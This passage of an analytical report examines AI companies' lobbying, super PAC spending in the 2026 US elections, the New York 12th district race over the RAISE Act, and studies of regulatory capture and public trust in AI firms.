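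The comparison is rough because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the two labs used the lobbying law's definition. Anthropic's spending since January is less than 0.02% of its revenue.

OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, copyright, security tests for its best models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Sam Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, though the company could still want one. Anthropic lobbied on issues including chip exports and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their own electricity. The filings don't show whether the lobbyists asked for the same things in private as the companies did in public.

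Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed at the White House on 29 September, at the end of the record quarter, to police themselves through internal controls and outside audits. Lobbying may have helped them avoid stricter measures. But the Hugging Face break-in in July gave the companies a reason to lobby and the government a reason to act, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the lobbying led to the agreement.

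### Whose money went into the elections

Two networks of super PACs did most of the spending on AI policy. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single, light federal law that would override state laws. It funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First, founded to oppose Leading the Future, wants stricter rules. Its parent organisation, the non-profit Public First Action, funds one super PAC for each party and a third that supports both. Tech workers back a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against candidates the industry supports.

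| Spender | Main source of the money | Raised or promised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors and one executive | $125 million from its main donors | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Anthropic and donors it need not name | $80 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers and other donors | $11.7 million | At least $1.3 million in the general election |
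| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million announced | $1.9 million by 22 June |
| Elon Musk | His own fortune | Not applicable | $515 million, of which he got $20.3 million back |

The totals for the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026) gives only about $36 million for groups that want looser regulation and $25.6 million for those that want more of it. These lower figures cover spending to the end of October and probably exclude overheads, state races and advertisements that do not ask for votes. Public First's side spent more than its opponents in the first count but less in the second, so it is unclear which side spent more overall.

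Either count contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, the head of a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, who told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

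#### Companies

Anthropic provided $40 million of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. The non-profit passed about $24 million to its super PACs, an amount that its other donors' $40 million would easily cover. But a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its money for elections, so the condition limits election spending less than it appears to.

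OpenAI gave nothing to super PACs. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told CNN in February that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). But OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving the super PAC Leading the Future, according to *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Meta planned to put $20 million into a committee for state elections in California and $45 million into one for other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) found that Meta's committees had spent 3% of that money by late June.

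#### Executives and investors

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff protested. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the opposing network.

Investors were the largest source of money for Leading the Future. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI, and its two founders gave $100 million. The network routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

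Musk gave over four times as much as the two AI networks spent together. Infobae's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026) puts his total at $515 million, while an earlier count in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) was $29 million lower. He supported Republicans generally, and most of his money went to groups with no particular position on AI. Although he owns much of a frontier lab, counting his donations as AI industry spending would be misleading.

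### How little of the capital this took

The next table compares each donor's political money with the capital the donor or their company has raised. Anthropic's figure leaves out money that appears in two announcements. Meta funds itself, so its yearly profit is the better comparison.

| Donor | Political money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million | About $200 billion raised in 2026 | 0.02% |
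| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | $137 billion raised by OpenAI in 2026 | 0.04% |
| Meta | $65 million announced | $62 billion profit in 2024 | 0.1% |
| Musk | $515 million | $85.7 billion from SpaceX's listing | 0.6% |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $100 million | Over $15 billion for new funds, announced in January 2026 | 0.7% |

The comparison only gives a sense of scale for the Brockmans and Musk, because they cannot spend their companies' capital as they please. It is more direct for Anthropic, which became the largest known donor to one side of the debate about AI law by giving one dollar in every 5,000 it raised in 2026.

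AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, expected campaigns at every level of government to spend a record $11.6 billion on advertisements in 2026, a tenth of what OpenAI raised in its March funding round. Outside groups had spent $3.1 billion on races for Congress by 24 October, and the AI networks accounted for only 2–4% of that, depending on the count. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which Leading the Future copied, spent $166 million. But the AI groups concentrated their money on a few dozen races, and in some of them they spent more than the candidates they were supporting.

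These proportions also limit how much the donations reveal about the donors' beliefs. A $40 million gift is weak evidence of what a company believes if the company would barely miss the money. The Trump administration's hostility toward Anthropic has probably hurt the company more than a gift of that size would.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and a few rich individuals gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry. The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on election money, argues that such spending drowns out ordinary voters. This is a fair objection to both networks. However, the Center's total combines gifts for and against stricter AI laws, so it is a better measure of how much the industry cares about policy than of how far the money pushed policy in one direction.

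### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most capable AI models. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat. Leading the Future made him its first major target.

Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent about $8 million against Bores. Citation Needed, which tracks election money, found that the network had spent nothing to oppose other candidates by July. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for both sides of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries nationwide. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent another $10 million to help Micah Lasher, Bores's fellow assembly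 member.

#### What the advertisements said

According to press reports during the campaign, Think Big attacked Bores largely over his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software the government uses in deporting immigrants. This was an effective subject for a Democratic primary and was unrelated to the RAISE Act.

The networks used the same approach elsewhere. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

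Voters learned nothing from such advertisements about the labs' forecasts or what the donors wanted from Congress. Any influence the money had on AI policy must have come mostly from helping friendly candidates win, or from making legislators grateful or afraid.

#### The result and the law

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

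Governor Kathy Hochul had already signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so his defeat could not have stopped it. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the version the legislature first passed. The industry therefore got a weaker law months before the primary, though that does not prove that lobbying was the reason. A federal law of the kind Leading the Future wants could still override the act.

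#### Why one race cannot settle what money does

The AI industry spent $8 million to defeat Bores, while other AI donors spent nearly twice as much to elect him. Bores lost, so spending by AI groups probably did not decide the race.

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him, as did Hochul, who had signed the RAISE Act. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* lists other prominent supporters, and Jewish Insider describes a campaign that focused heavily on Israel. Lasher won by four points, so any of these could have made the difference. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him well known in a crowded field. The result alone can't show how the spending affected the race.

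Success rates across many races do not show how much the money mattered either, because donors choose whom to support. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, as did ten of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If each of its candidates had an 85% chance of winning without help, about 41 would have been expected to win anyway. Only two of the 40 candidates Musk backed with at least $100,000 won. He spent at least $215 million supporting Ken Paxton for the Senate in Texas, and Paxton got less than 43% of the vote. Leading the Future had a much higher success rate with $54 million than Musk had with half a billion, mostly because they picked different candidates and it was a bad year for Republicans.

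Political spending can also scare legislators. One who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and this would not show up in election results. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating to candidates open to AI regulation because he worried about this effect. The attack on Bores therefore seems to have brought in money for the other side, and it led to the staff protests that cost Leading the Future $25 million.

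Leading the Future became more cautious too. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and suggested that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives another explanation, that Leading the Future thought spending had more effect in primaries, where fewer voters know the candidates. Both explanations could be true.

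### What the donors may get from the new Congress

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law. This is a little awkward for Anthropic, because the draft bill it had shown Congress would have overridden significant parts of such state laws.

Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the advertisement about MAGA, now wants "federal guardrails" and says AI could "destroy our kids". Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, and both candidates lost.

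Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress will fear voters more than the industry's money. This is plausible for an issue voters care about, but most AI law will be made in details they never hear of. Leading the Future also has the easier task, because it mainly needs to prevent laws. A bill must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so a donor with a few dozen friendly legislators can often weaken or block it.

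Votes in the new Congress will be a better test of the spending's influence on AI policy than any election result. Researchers could record what each candidate said about AI before receiving money, then compare the later votes of members who held the same views but had different donors. This method would miss any influence on bills that never came to a vote.

### Three studies of influence

Researchers have also studied the AI industry's influence outside elections, using interviews, news articles and public comments.

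For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry tries to influence US rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than to strict rules that keep out new companies.

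Interviews can uncover methods that leave no public record, such as a friendly briefing that changes how an official sees a problem, but they cannot establish how often this happens or whether it works. The count of 15 out of 17 reflects what these experts thought worth mentioning, and they may have learned their views from one another because they work in the same small field. The interviews also predate the super PACs, so they don't cover the largest sums.

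In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways regulatory capture can occur and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common were attempts to influence public debate and the evasion or disputed interpretation of laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The companies and their allies most often justified themselves by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or would harm the national interest. OpenAI argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would stifle innovation and harm the national interest.

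The study is a useful catalogue that can help readers recognise arguments many companies have made before. But capture requires a decision that would have been different without the company's efforts, and the 249 instances are not all proven cases of that. A company can break a copyright law, for example, without capturing anyone. Reporters also write more about conflict and scandal than about failed lobbying. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, although they say they do not measure how much of it occurs. Calling it an emergency requires evidence about outcomes, which a count of mechanisms in news reports does not provide.

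*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 requests about AI from ten federal agencies. It tested the theory of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers used AI models to find every source that a comment cited, and checked samples of the results by hand.

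Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Every kind of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organisations made more than half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators.

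A citation count measures how much evidence a comment contains, but not how good it is or whether an official believed it. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 claim about how much AI infrastructure could add to GDP growth rested on an internal estimate. A claim like that adds nothing to a count of outside sources, but it may still impress the White House. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its data, and they could not see private meetings.

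Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If companies supply less evidence and still get more of what they want, their influence must come from something else, perhaps access or officials' fear of harming an important industry. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may quote a company's comment mainly to protect a rule in court.

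### Whether people trust the companies

Americans have become more worried about AI, though this doesn't show whether they trust the companies' warnings. In an NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area. The Pew Research Center found that 58% feared the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

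Pew's 2025 survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring trust. It found that 59% of the public and 55% of the AI experts it asked had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Sixty-two per cent of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. A company that asks for regulation is therefore asking people to move power from companies to the government, when most of them have little confidence in either.

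None of these polls measured whether people believe the labs' forecasts. Someone who distrusts a company may still believe its warning that its product is dangerous, because few companies say that about their own products. The exit poll is consistent with this, but also with voters dismissing talk of extinction and disliking higher electricity bills. Some politicians have used the warnings against the companies. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their AI could cause human extinction.

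There is even less evidence about officials. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency staff, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Officials who work on AI may also value such comments, but they often cannot check a lab's data the way environmental regulators can check measurements of air or water.

An experiment could measure trust in the labs more directly. Researchers could show the same forecast to randomly assigned groups, attributing it to a frontier lab for one group, to a university for another and giving no source to a third, and then ask how likely it is to come true. The differences would show how much people discount a forecast because of who made it. Repeating the experiment with congressional staff would help show whether the people who write the laws do the same.
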